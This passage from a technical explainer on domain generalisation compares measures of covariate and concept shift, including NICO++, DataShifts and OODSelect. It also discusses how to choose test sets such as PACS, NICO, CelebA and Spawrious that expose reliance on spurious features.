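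M_cov = the largest value of |L_tr(h₁, h₂) − L_te(h₁, h₂)| over all h₁, h₂ in H

M_cpt(max) = the larger of L_tr(f_tr, f_te) and L_te(f_tr, f_te)

M_cpt(min) = the smaller of the same two numbers

H is the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all those a ResNet-50 can represent. M_cov is large if some pair of classifiers in H agrees on almost all images from one distribution, training or test, and disagrees on almost all images from the other. If H contains every possible function, M_cov equals ½ ∫ |p_tr(x) − p_te(x)| dx, which is 1 when the two distributions share no images.

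To estimate M_cov, Zhang and colleagues trained a pair of ResNet-50 networks together from random weights, once with L_tr − L_te as the objective and once with L_te − L_tr, and took the larger absolute value. For concept shift, they approximated f_tr with a network trained to recognise the categories in the source domains and f_te with one trained in the target domains, then ran both networks on both sets of images. Each run used two source domains, two target domains and five categories, all chosen at random.

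| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (min) | Concept shift (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS (photographs from four older collections) | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 |
| NICO | 0.276 | – | 0.298 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.195 | – | 0.476 |
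| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.134 | – | 0.569 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

NICO++ has the highest covariate shift in the table and the lowest concept shift. Its makers argue that this is what a good benchmark should have, and support the claim with a pair of bounds. Let ε_tr(h) and ε_te(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in training and testing. If H contains h and both labelling functions, then:

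M_cpt(max) − M_cov − ε_tr(h) ≤ ε_te(h) ≤ ε_tr(h) + M_cov + M_cpt(min)

The proof of the lower bound takes two steps. First, moving from test images to training images changes the rate of disagreement between h and f_te by at most M_cov, by the definition of M_cov, so ε_te(h) ≥ L_tr(f_te, h) − M_cov. Second, the triangle inequality on the training images gives L_tr(f_te, h) ≥ L_tr(f_tr, f_te) − ε_tr(h). Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same bound with L_te(f_tr, f_te) in place of L_tr(f_tr, f_te), and the theorem uses the larger of the two.

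If the lower bound is above zero, no training method that fits the source domains well can remove that much error, which is a sound reason to want little concept shift in a benchmark. The argument for large covariate shift is weaker. Raising M_cov lowers the guaranteed minimum error, but only by making the bound less informative. The better reason for wanting covariate shift, which Zhang and colleagues also give, is that a test of generalisation has to be hard.

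### The disagreement over PACS

The two papers define slightly different things. Correlation shift concerns features that do not determine the label, while concept shift in NICO++ concerns the labelling rule for whole images. Both values could be right if people had labelled sketches and photographs by different rules. That is unlikely for everyday objects, so the NICO++ procedure may not measure the labelling rule.

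MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended onto patches of photographs, and each background photograph counts as a domain. A 7 keeps its label on every background, so the concept shift should be close to zero. The published estimates are 0.243 and 0.449, so the procedure can produce high estimates when there is little or no concept shift.

The likely cause is the use of trained networks on images outside the support of their training data. A network trained on photographs and paintings has seen no labelled sketches, so its predictions for sketches depend on its starting weights, its architecture and the features it happened to learn. If the network trained on the target domains labels nearly all of its own images correctly, L_te(f_tr, f_te) is close to the source network's error rate on the target domains. A value of 0.537 for PACS would then mean that a plainly trained network got about half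 the images wrong in the harder direction, which covariate shift alone can cause.

If this explanation is right, the estimate should change with how the networks are trained, even when the images and labels stay the same. Other results in the NICO++ paper suggest that it would. With all 80 categories and six training domains, plain training from random weights reached 54.0% and 55.6% accuracy on two sets of unseen domains. Starting from ImageNet weights raised these figures to 77.5% and 79.2%. If the target network were perfect, the estimated concept shift would therefore be about 0.45 with random starting weights and 0.22 with ImageNet weights.

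The covariate estimates also look too low. The domains of PACS share no images, so with unrestricted classifiers M_cov would be 1. Zhang and colleagues show that in the two-class case M_cov equals twice the best accuracy at telling source images from target images, minus one. The published 0.325 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of only 66%, and a ResNet-50 should easily do better on pictures in different styles. Any pair of trained networks gives only a lower estimate of the maximum, and these pairs were probably far from the best.

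The lower bound also makes the two estimates for PACS hard to reconcile. If a single network trained on all four domains labelled almost every image correctly, both of its error rates would be near zero, and the theorem would require M_cpt(max) to be no larger than M_cov. The published values are 0.537 and 0.325 respectively. A ResNet-50 can probably fit all the domains at once, in which case at least one value is wrong or the two use different losses. The finding that concept shift exceeds covariate shift on older benchmarks is therefore unreliable, and so is the claim that changes of background in NICO++ are as strong as changes of style in PACS.

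The 0.00 from OoD-Bench does not measure the labelling rule either, and a diversity shift of 0.81 leaves little shared probability mass on which to apply that method. Classifying PACS as covariate shift still depends on judgement.

### What the data cannot determine

Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the difficulty is more general. An earlier line of theory measures concept shift as the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over target inputs, where f_S and f_T are the source and target labelling functions. This average requires values of f_S at target inputs, some of which may never occur in the source domain.

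Let Z be a region with probability zero in the source domain and probability P_T(Z) > 0 in the target domain. Replace f_S inside Z by any constant c between 0 and 1. The source distribution is exactly the same as before, because it contains no inputs from Z, so the new function is just as valid a description of the source labels. But the average of f_S over the target domain is now:

(a fixed part from outside Z) + c · P_T(Z)

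The average can take any value in a range of width P_T(Z), the share of the target domain that lies outside the source support, so no amount of source data can determine it. If 5% of the target images are outside the source support, the range is at most 0.05 wide. If all of them are, as in PACS, the average can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

A tester can avoid this result by using outside knowledge, for instance by asking the people who labelled the photographs to label the sketches too. Switching to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions, does not avoid it. As Zhang and colleagues show, this divergence splits exactly into a covariate part and a concept part, but the covariate part is infinite when the domains share no images.

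### Pairing source and target points

Chen and Xia's solution is to compare each source point with nearby target points instead of with the same point in the other domain. They find the pairs by optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. A coupling γ is a plan that specifies how much probability to move from each source point x_S to each target point x_T. Their covariate shift is the cost of the best plan:

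S_cov = min over γ of { ∫ d(x_S, x_T) dγ + β · H(γ) }

Here d is a distance between inputs, and H(γ) is the relative entropy of the plan compared with pairing points at random. It is zero for random pairing and grows as the pairing becomes more definite. Let γ* be the plan that gives the minimum. The concept shift is the average difference between the labels of paired points:

S_cpt = ∫ W₁(P_S(Y|x_S), P_T(Y|x_T)) dγ*

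W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two label distributions. When the labels are 0 and 1, it equals the difference between the two probabilities of label 1.

The entropy term (with β above zero) guarantees a single best plan. Without it, plans can tie. For example, if source points at 0 and 1 are moved to target points at 2 and 3, the total distance is the same whichever goes to which, but the labels might match under one plan and differ under the other. If the two domains have identical inputs and deterministic labels, setting β to zero pairs every point with itself and gives the usual concept shift.

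The measures lead to a bound on the target error of any classifier h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt

L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, the fastest rate at which its output can change with distance. L and L′ are the fastest rates at which the loss can change with the true label and with the prediction, and both are 1 for absolute loss. Between a source point and its partner, the prediction changes by at most L_h times the distance, and the label changes by the label difference. The loss therefore changes by at most L′ times the change in prediction plus L times the change in label.

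### An example with three points per domain

Suppose each domain has three equally likely points on a line. The source points are at 0, 4 and 8, and the target points at 1, 5 and 9. The plan with the shortest total distance moves each source point one unit to the right.

| Source point | Label | Target point | Label | Distance | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
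| 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With β = 0, S_cov is 1 and S_cpt is 1/3. The usual concept shift has no definite value, since the domains share no points. One classifier might assign label 1 to everything above 6, and another to everything above 4.5. Both fit the source data perfectly, but the first disagrees with the target labels at one point in three and the second at none. The NICO++ procedure could return either value, depending on which classifier the training produced.

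The bound can be checked on a classifier whose output is 0 up to x = 4, rises linearly to 1 at x = 8, and stays there. It makes no errors on the source points, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/4. On the target points its outputs are 0, 0.25 and 1, so its average absolute error is 0.25. The bound is 0 + ¼ × 1 + ⅓ = 0.58, which holds but is more than twice the true error. If the output rose from 0 to 1 between x = 5.5 and x = 6 instead, the Lipschitz constant would be 2 and the bound would be 2.33, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1.

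The example also shows a limitation of the new definition. The rule "label 1 above 4.5" is right for all six points, so the labelling rule may not have changed, yet S_cpt is 1/3. A positive value means that neighbouring points in the two domains have different labels, which can happen because the rule changed or because the target points moved across an existing boundary. Chen and Xia have made the quantity unique, but S_cpt alone still cannot show whether P(Y|X) differs between photographs and sketches.

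Differences in class frequencies raise S_cpt too, because any complete pairing must then match some points across classes. A tester should therefore balance the classes first, as with OoD-Bench.

### Estimating the quantities with DataShifts

S_cov is hard to estimate from real data mainly because points drawn from the same distribution can be far apart in high dimensions. Two independent points from a 70-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically about √140 ≈ 12 units apart. When two samples are matched point by point, the distances between matched points are therefore large even if both samples come from the same distribution. More data barely helps, because the error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d) for N points in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in 70 dimensions would take 2⁷⁰ times as many points.

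Chen and Xia remove most of this error by measuring how far apart two samples from the same domain are. They split the source sample into halves S′ and S″ and the target sample into halves T′ and T″, and compute:

S_cov estimate = √| ½W(S′, T′)² + ½W(S″, T″)² − ½W(S′, S″)² − ½W(T′, T″)² |

W is the transport cost with the entropy term included. If both costs between domains were 13 and both costs within domains were 12, the estimate would be √(169 − 144) = 5, and the uncorrected value would be 13. Squaring makes sense because the expected squared distance between a point from each of two standard normal distributions in d dimensions, with means t apart, is 2d + t². Subtracting 2d, the part due to sampling, leaves t². In the paper's simulations with normal distributions, the corrected estimate stayed accurate as the dimension rose.

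Their DataShifts algorithm works as follows:

1. **Collect the inputs.** Take labelled samples from both domains, usually as features from a trained network, and choose β (0.01 by default).
2. **Estimate covariate shift.** Split each sample in half, compute the four transport costs with the Sinkhorn algorithm (a fast iterative method), and combine them as above.
3. **Estimate concept shift.** Compute the best plan between the full samples, then average the label differences over all pairs, weighted by the plan.
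4. **Compute the bound, if wanted.** Add the source error to the two shifts, each multiplied by its Lipschitz constants.

Step 3 compares single observed labels, so label noise inflates the estimate. In the original Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped. If the features contain only the digit's shape, P(Y|X) is the same in every environment and the true S_cpt is 0. But two images of the same shape have different labels with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the estimate would be close to 0.375. If the features contain only colour, the true value between the pooled training environments and the test environment is 0.75, and the estimate would be about 0.78. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is zero for deterministic labels and bound it in terms of the label noise in the two domains.

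The choice of β also matters, because its effect depends on the scale of the features. In the three-point example, β = 0.2 leaves the pairs practically unchanged, though it raises the covariate shift from 1 to 1.22 before any correction. If all the coordinates were 1,000 times smaller, the same β would make the pairing almost random and raise S_cpt from 0.33 to about 0.55. Features should therefore be on a fixed scale in any comparison.

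For image features, the experiments are better evidence than the proofs, whose guarantees are weaker than they may appear. DataShifts uses one value of β for both estimates, but the proof that the corrected covariate estimate converges covers only β = 0, and the proof for concept shift needs β above zero. The guarantees also hold only from some minimum sample size. In the underlying theorem, with d features, that size grows faster than ε^−(d+2) as the permitted error ε falls below 1. With 128 features and ε = 0.5, this factor alone exceeds 10³⁹.

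### Results on Colored MNIST and PACS

Chen and Xia tested the bound on both datasets with ERM, CORAL and MMD. CORAL and MMD train a network to produce similar features in different domains. For Colored MNIST they trained a small convolutional network with 128 features for 5,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. For PACS they trained a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features for 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20. They compared the pooled training domains with the test domain at each checkpoint, using β = 0.2. The classifier h in the bound was only the last, linear layer, whose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute.

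On Colored MNIST, the bound followed the test error closely from checkpoint to checkpoint. CORAL and MMD tended to have lower bounds and lower errors than ERM, which suggests that reducing the covariate shift between features helped. On PACS, the bound was much looser but still followed the trend of the test error within each run. Both results are plotted with one point per checkpoint, and the features change throughout training, so there is no single value for PACS to compare with 0.00 and 0.537.

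The bound was tighter on a problem with fewer dimensions. In a competition to predict the heat stability of mutated enzymes from 20 numerical features, Chen and Xia trained a three-layer network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. The bound was generally just above the actual error, and they attribute the poor generalisation mainly to concept shift. The bound is probably loose on PACS because the covariate term multiplies a distance between 2,048-dimensional features by a worst-case rate of change.

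DataShifts needs labels from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly, so its bound is of little use for predicting accuracy on a new domain. It is useful for diagnosis, such as checking whether a training method that brought the features of two domains closer together also paired images with different labels.

### Scoring covariate shift in video

*Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi and Clark, 2026) uses a simpler score for video from cameras people wear while they work or do chores. The benchmark has 20,096 clips from eight locations, and each clip shows one of nine kinds of activity. Following the argument from NICO++, Vaseqi and Clark wanted large covariate shift and little concept shift.

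Vaseqi and Clark tried to limit concept shift by grouping 203 detailed activity labels into 9 broad categories, such as food preparation and gardening. Argo1M, an earlier benchmark, has 60 classes named after verbs, and its labels can be inconsistent. One clip of someone tearing a sachet is labelled "tear", while a similar clip is labelled "open". The same methods averaged 55.7% accuracy on the new benchmark, compared with a best result of 24.9% on Argo1M. Part of that gain must come from having fewer classes. Inconsistent labels are also ordinary label noise, not concept shift, unless the inconsistency varies between domains.

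To score covariate shift, they group the features of all clips into clusters with k-means and replace each clip's features with the centre of its nearest cluster. The average of these centres over a domain is the domain's prototype. They then measure the distances from that prototype to the prototypes of the other seven domains, and combine the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances:

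domain shift score = μ + 2σ

| Domain | μ | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6.30 | 0.24 | 6.78 |
| Facebook Reality Labs office | 1.72 | 2.09 | 5.90 |
| Minnesota | 1.45 | 2.05 | 5.55 |
| United Kingdom | 1.41 | 1.96 | 5.33 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.34 | 1.99 | 5.32 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 1.41 | 1.95 | 5.31 |
| Italy | 1.34 | 1.98 | 5.30 |
| Japan | 1.53 | 1.86 | 5.25 |

India is clearly different from the rest, with a prototype about 6 units from every other prototype. This one large distance accounts for most of σ in the other seven rows, so their scores mainly reflect how far each domain is from India. Japan has the lowest score even though its mean distance is the third highest. The mean distance, or the distance to the nearest training domain, would be easier to interpret than these scores.

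India's score may also include label shift, since its videos contain an unusually large share of food preparation. The method allows prototypes to be computed separately for each class, which would reduce this problem. Vaseqi and Clark report that accuracy is lower on domains with higher scores, but this evidence is limited because there are only eight domains and six of the scores lie within 0.30 of each other.

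### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it needs | What it assumes | What it returns | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OoD-Bench | Labelled images from both environments, and a network trained to tell them apart | A fixed labelling rule and equal class frequencies | Diversity shift and correlation shift, each between 0 and 1 by definition | To find out whether unfamiliar features or misleading shared features dominate |
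| NICO++ measures | Labelled images from both sides, and networks trained on each | That trained networks reproduce the true labelling rules, which is plausible only where supports overlap | One value for covariate shift and two for concept shift | When both sides contain similar images but may follow different labelling rules, such as scans from two hospitals with the same equipment |
| DataShifts | Labelled features from both domains, a distance and a value for β; the bound also needs Lipschitz constants and the source error | Meaningful distances between features, little label noise and equal class frequencies | A transport distance, an average label difference between neighbours and an optional error bound | When supports do not overlap, or to follow one network's features during training |
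| Ego4OOD score | Features from several domains, without class labels | That average features capture the important differences, and that domains have a similar mix of classes | One covariate score per domain, in the units of the features | For a quick check for unusual domains, when concept shift is not in question |

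## Choosing test sets for each kind of shift

None of these measures is reliable enough on its own for choosing a test set. A tester also needs to know what the images show, how the makers split them, and how high a classifier could score on them for the wrong reasons.

### Test sets with new conditions

Six widely used datasets take their test images from conditions that the training images do not cover. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) included four of them (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) in DomainBed, a shared testbed of seven datasets.

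| Dataset | Images | Classes | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four locations of wildlife cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 455,954 | 2 | Five hospitals that supplied tissue slides |
| DomainNet | about 587,000 | 345 | Six styles, from photographs to quick doodles |
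| NICO++ | about 232,000 | 80 | Settings such as grass, water or dim light |

PACS includes sketches, which have little colour or texture, so it tests whether a classifier can recognise an object without its usual colour and texture. That ability matters less for a classifier that will only receive photographs. Office-Home poses a similar problem with 65 classes and only about 60 images per class in each domain, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of training data. DomainNet has far more images and more styles.

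Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 are closer to practical use. Terra Incognita's pictures come from wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures have much the same background, and a classifier can learn to associate that background with the animals common there. Camelyon17 consists of small patches of tissue, with or without a tumour, from hospitals that differ in their patients and in how they stain slides and capture images. NICO++ contains only photographs and varies the surroundings, which separates the effect of setting from that of style.

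A large number of images can make a test set seem more informative than it is. Camelyon17 has nearly half a million images, but they come from only five hospitals. Testing on thousands of patches from one unseen hospital gives a precise accuracy for that hospital but very little information about how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

### Test sets with broken correlations

The datasets in this group show the same settings in training and testing, but change how often each setting goes with each class. Ye and colleagues made two such splits from existing photographs. For NICO, the task is to tell animals from vehicles. Snow and beach have the same counts, and so do forest and grass, so each number below applies to both settings named in its column:

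| Environment | Animals: snow, beach (each) | Vehicles: snow, beach (each) | Animals: forest, grass (each) | Vehicles: forest, grass (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 10 | 400 | 400 | 10 |
| Training 2 | 20 | 390 | 390 | 20 |
| Validation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Test | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The counts imply that a classifier that ignores the object and answers "vehicle" for snow and beaches and "animal" for forest and grass would score 97.6% and 95.1% in the two training environments, 50% in validation and 10% in testing. A classifier that used only the object should not do worse in testing than in training, so a large drop on this split is good evidence of reliance on the setting. However, the test environment has only 400 images. An accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

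For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature:

| Environment | Blond men | Blond women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 462 | 11,671 | 11,671 | 462 |
| Training 2 | 924 | 11,209 | 11,209 | 924 |
| Test | 362 | 362 | 362 | 362 |

This test set removes the correlation, whereas the NICO one reverses it. A classifier that used gender alone would be right on 96.2% and 92.4% of the images in the two training sets and 50% of the test images. It would get every blond man wrong and every blond woman right, but its average accuracy would hide this. Testers should therefore report accuracy for each of the four groups, or at least for the worst one. The group counts add up to 49,980, but the paper gives the total as 27,040, so anyone rebuilding the split should check it against the released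 code.

### Why only some datasets suit rotation

On PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, Ye and colleagues follow the standard practice of holding out each domain in turn, training on the others and averaging the results. This leave-one-domain-out testing works well when the domains are interchangeable, as Terra Incognita's four camera locations are. It yields four tests from one dataset, and a method can't look good just because the tester held out an easy location. For Camelyon17, which has an official split, they keep the training and test hospitals fixed.

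They also keep the splits of NICO, CelebA and Colored MNIST fixed, because rotating the held-out environment would remove the shift these splits are meant to test. Suppose a tester held out NICO's first training environment and trained on the second together with the designed test environment. The training data would then have 110 animals and 400 vehicles on snow. Snow would indicate a vehicle in both the training data and the held-out images, so the classifier that ignores the object would score 97.6% on the held-out images.

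That classifier would score 95.1% with the second training environment held out and 10% with the designed test environment held out. Its average over the three rotations would be 67.6%, which looks respectable even though the classifier never uses the object. On CelebA, the gender rule would average 79.5%.

### Spawrious: correlations by design

The NICO and CelebA splits depend on finding enough photographs of unusual combinations, such as vehicles in forests. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) instead generated the images for *Spawrious* with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.4. The benchmark has about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. A second model captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded pictures whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

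Spawrious has two designs, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images show a background that all four breeds share. In the many-to-many design, a pair of breeds goes with a pair of backgrounds, and the pairs swap in testing. These are the hard versions:

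| Breed | One-to-one: usual training background | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training 1, training 2 | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert or mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert or mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Mountain, desert | Beach or snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Mountain, desert | Beach or snow |

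In both, a classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong. The medium one-to-one version is less clean because it combines a broken correlation with an unfamiliar background. All its test images of corgis have snow behind them, and no training image has snow.

The two designs also differ in how much a training method could learn from them. In the one-to-one design, the share of usual backgrounds falls from 97% to 87% between the training environments, so a method that looks for unstable correlations can detect the change. In the many-to-many design, each pair of breeds appears only with its own pair of backgrounds in both training environments. Bulldogs and dachshunds, for example, never appear in a desert or on a mountain. Nothing in the training data shows that the background is less reliable than the dog, so a method can do well only if it happens to rely on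 the dog for some other reason.

Lynch and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On the hard one-to-one version, plain training (ERM) reached 65.7%, IRM 63.8% and MMD-AAE, which makes features similar across environments, 72.6%. On the hard many-to-many version, the figures were 47.0%, 44.5% and 58.3%. MMD-AAE clearly beat plain training on both, but Lynch and colleagues graded the versions as easy, medium or hard by how well a plainly trained classifier did on them. Choosing a version because plain training does badly on it may exaggerate the gap.

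An image generator may draw a corgi differently in snow and in a jungle, and a caption that mentions a dog does not confirm the breed. Some errors that look like reliance on the background could instead come from badly drawn dogs.

### How large a change in the correlation has to be

The correlation between a feature and the label can change in a test set, and a classifier that relies on that feature can still score highest. In the original Colored MNIST, shape alone gives 75% accuracy in every environment, and colour alone gives 85% on the two training environments combined. If colour's accuracy fell on a test set but stayed above 75%, a classifier using colour alone would still beat one using shape alone.

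Imagine classifiers that go by colour on a randomly chosen fraction w of the images and by shape on the rest. If colour mismatches the label in a fraction p of the test images, then:

ordinary accuracy = 0.75 + 0.10 · w

test accuracy = 0.75 + (0.25 − p) · w

| Colour mismatch in testing (p) | Shape alone | Colour alone | As reliance on colour grows, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 90% | rises |
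| 20% | 75% | 80% | rises |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | stays the same |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | falls |
| 90% | 75% | 10% | falls |

When p is 20%, colour is less reliable than it was in training, but the classifier that does best on the test set still uses only colour. Ignoring colour improves test accuracy only when p exceeds 25%. Above that value, test accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises, whereas below it the two rise together.

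In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, out-of-distribution accuracy no longer rises with in-distribution accuracy. They call a benchmark misspecified if it does not meet the conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well on a misspecified benchmark.

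The same article describes a dataset of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital whose images come from patients already being treated, but it will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A test set from a second hospital can expose the problem only if it includes enough collapsed lungs without tubes.

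### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are very often more accurate on shifted data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two accuracies for many models. They were strongly correlated on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), on satellite and wildlife images, and on a synthetic object-pose task. The correlations held across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training durations. They were weaker on Camelyon17 and on some of the artificial distortions in CIFAR-10-C.

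A later paper by Salaudeen and others states the property as a formula. For every model f,

| Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f)) | ≤ ε

Here acc_ID is ordinary accuracy, acc_OOD is accuracy on the shifted data, a is a constant and ε is a small tolerance. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point of accuracy is harder to gain. Models that do better on ordinary data also do better on shifted data if a is positive, but do worse if a is negative. The formula has no intercept, so its line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, but centring the transformed accuracies before computing their correlation removes this restriction.

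In a 2022 study of transfer learning, Wenzel and co-authors fine-tuned networks on many image datasets and similarly found that accuracy on unshifted data was the best predictor of accuracy on shifted data. The strength of the relation varied between datasets, but they saw no trade-off between the two accuracies.

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute these results to faults in the test sets, though the results could also be read to mean that spurious features seldom matter in practice and that developers should simply make models more accurate. The team audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend using the few that do not, and looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the change.

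If Terra Incognita resembles the sites where a classifier will be used, a rising line there is useful because it means ordinary accuracy is a good guide for choosing a model. But the line is not evidence that the model ignores backgrounds. Choosing only datasets without the line also has a drawback, because it selects for cases where plain training does badly, and those may be rarer in use than in the resulting benchmark.

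A rising line is also a weaker warning than it seems. The classifiers in the coloured-digit formulas differ only in how much they use colour, but real networks also differ in general skill. If some recognise shapes much better than others, both accuracies can rise together even on a test where relying on colour does harm, so the result depends on which models are compared. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in real data where accuracy on shifted data falls as accuracy on ordinary data rises. It attributes them to features that predict the label in ordinary data but mislead on shifted data. The models in those cases differed in random seed and length of training, which is a narrower comparison than one across architectures.

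Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce a falling line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's shifted error in this setting. A tester who sees a falling line should therefore check the training labels before attributing the pattern to the background.

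### Failures hidden inside an average

A test set can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many images on which better models do worse. Suppose that, from the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on four fifths of the images and falls from 50% to 30% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 58% to 70%, which hides the fall on the remaining fifth.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such images:

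1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and record the ordinary accuracy of each.
2. Record which shifted images each model classifies correctly.
3. Give every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and weighted shifted accuracy as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight near a chosen number of images.
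4. Compute the correlation on the selected images for models that played no part in the selection.

They counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a falling line, and looked for the largest set of images that had one.

| Held-out data | Images | Largest set with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
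| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all images and −0.60 across the 55,000 selected ones. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 for a selected set of 1,000. The excluded images resembled the training data, with bobcats centred in the frame in daylight, while the selected ones included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. PACS has too few images like the selected ones to be a good choice for studying spurious features, which fits its estimated correlation shift of 0.00. Terra Incognita's estimate is also 0.00, but its large diversity shift may have left OoD-Bench too little shared data to detect a correlation.

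A search through thousands of images for a set that produces a falling line could find one by chance. Using separate models in step 4 partly guards against this, and randomly selected images still showed a strong positive correlation. Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a picture of a bobcat is labelled "coyote", better models will disagree with the label more often, so a set of such pictures will show a falling line with no spurious feature involved. Salaudeen and colleagues found almost no correlation among the images that models most often misclassified, which is evidence against general difficulty as the cause but does not rule out mislabelled images for which weak models sometimes predict the incorrect label. A tester should look through the selected images before drawing a conclusion.

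The search also takes a lot of computation. It continues until adding one more model changes the overall correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models for Camelyon17. A check that takes much less computation is to train one network on images with the object masked out. The test can expose reliance on the background if this network does well on ordinary data and badly on the shifted data, but not if it does well on both.

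### Testing at several degrees of shift

The coloured digits also show why testing one degree of shift is not enough. Colour is a helpful feature in the 20% environment and a very harmful one in the 90% environment, so a tester who used only one of them would reach a conclusion that is correct there but misleading about the other.

The 2022 paper on inverse correlations arranges real datasets in a similar order, by size of shift. When the shift is small, such as from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, accuracy on the original test set closely predicts accuracy on the shifted one. As the shift grows, more features become misleading and this relation tends to break down. When the shift is extreme, most of the features that were predictive become misleading, and a network can learn hardly any that still work. This order is only a general expectation, because a large change of style does not necessarily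 make any particular feature point to the wrong class.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) varies the degree of shift directly, using faces and digits. It has four levels of change in how common each hair or digit colour is, and six in how strongly colour is correlated with the label. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on data with a strong link between colour and label reached 95% accuracy on ordinary images and 20% on shifted ones early in training. Accuracy on the shifted images recovered slightly after about 200 steps but stayed below 50%. The gap was small when only the proportions of the colours changed, so a single "colour shift" score would combine two quite different problems.

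Results on one shifted test set may not carry over to another, either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this for language models, and the statistical point applies to images too. Scores on two shifted sets can agree merely because both depend on ordinary accuracy. The partial correlation removes that common cause:

r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

In this example, A and B are the scores on the two shifted sets, and C is ordinary accuracy. If A and B correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with C at 0.9, the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for C, is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, which is close to zero. In the study itself, the partial correlation was strongly positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ from one model to another.

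For spurious features with known groups, testing at several degrees needs no extra images. Let A_usual be the accuracy on images where the setting matches the class as in training, and A_unusual the accuracy on the rest. If a fraction q of the images in use will have the usual setting, the expected accuracy is:

q · A_usual + (1 − q) · A_unusual

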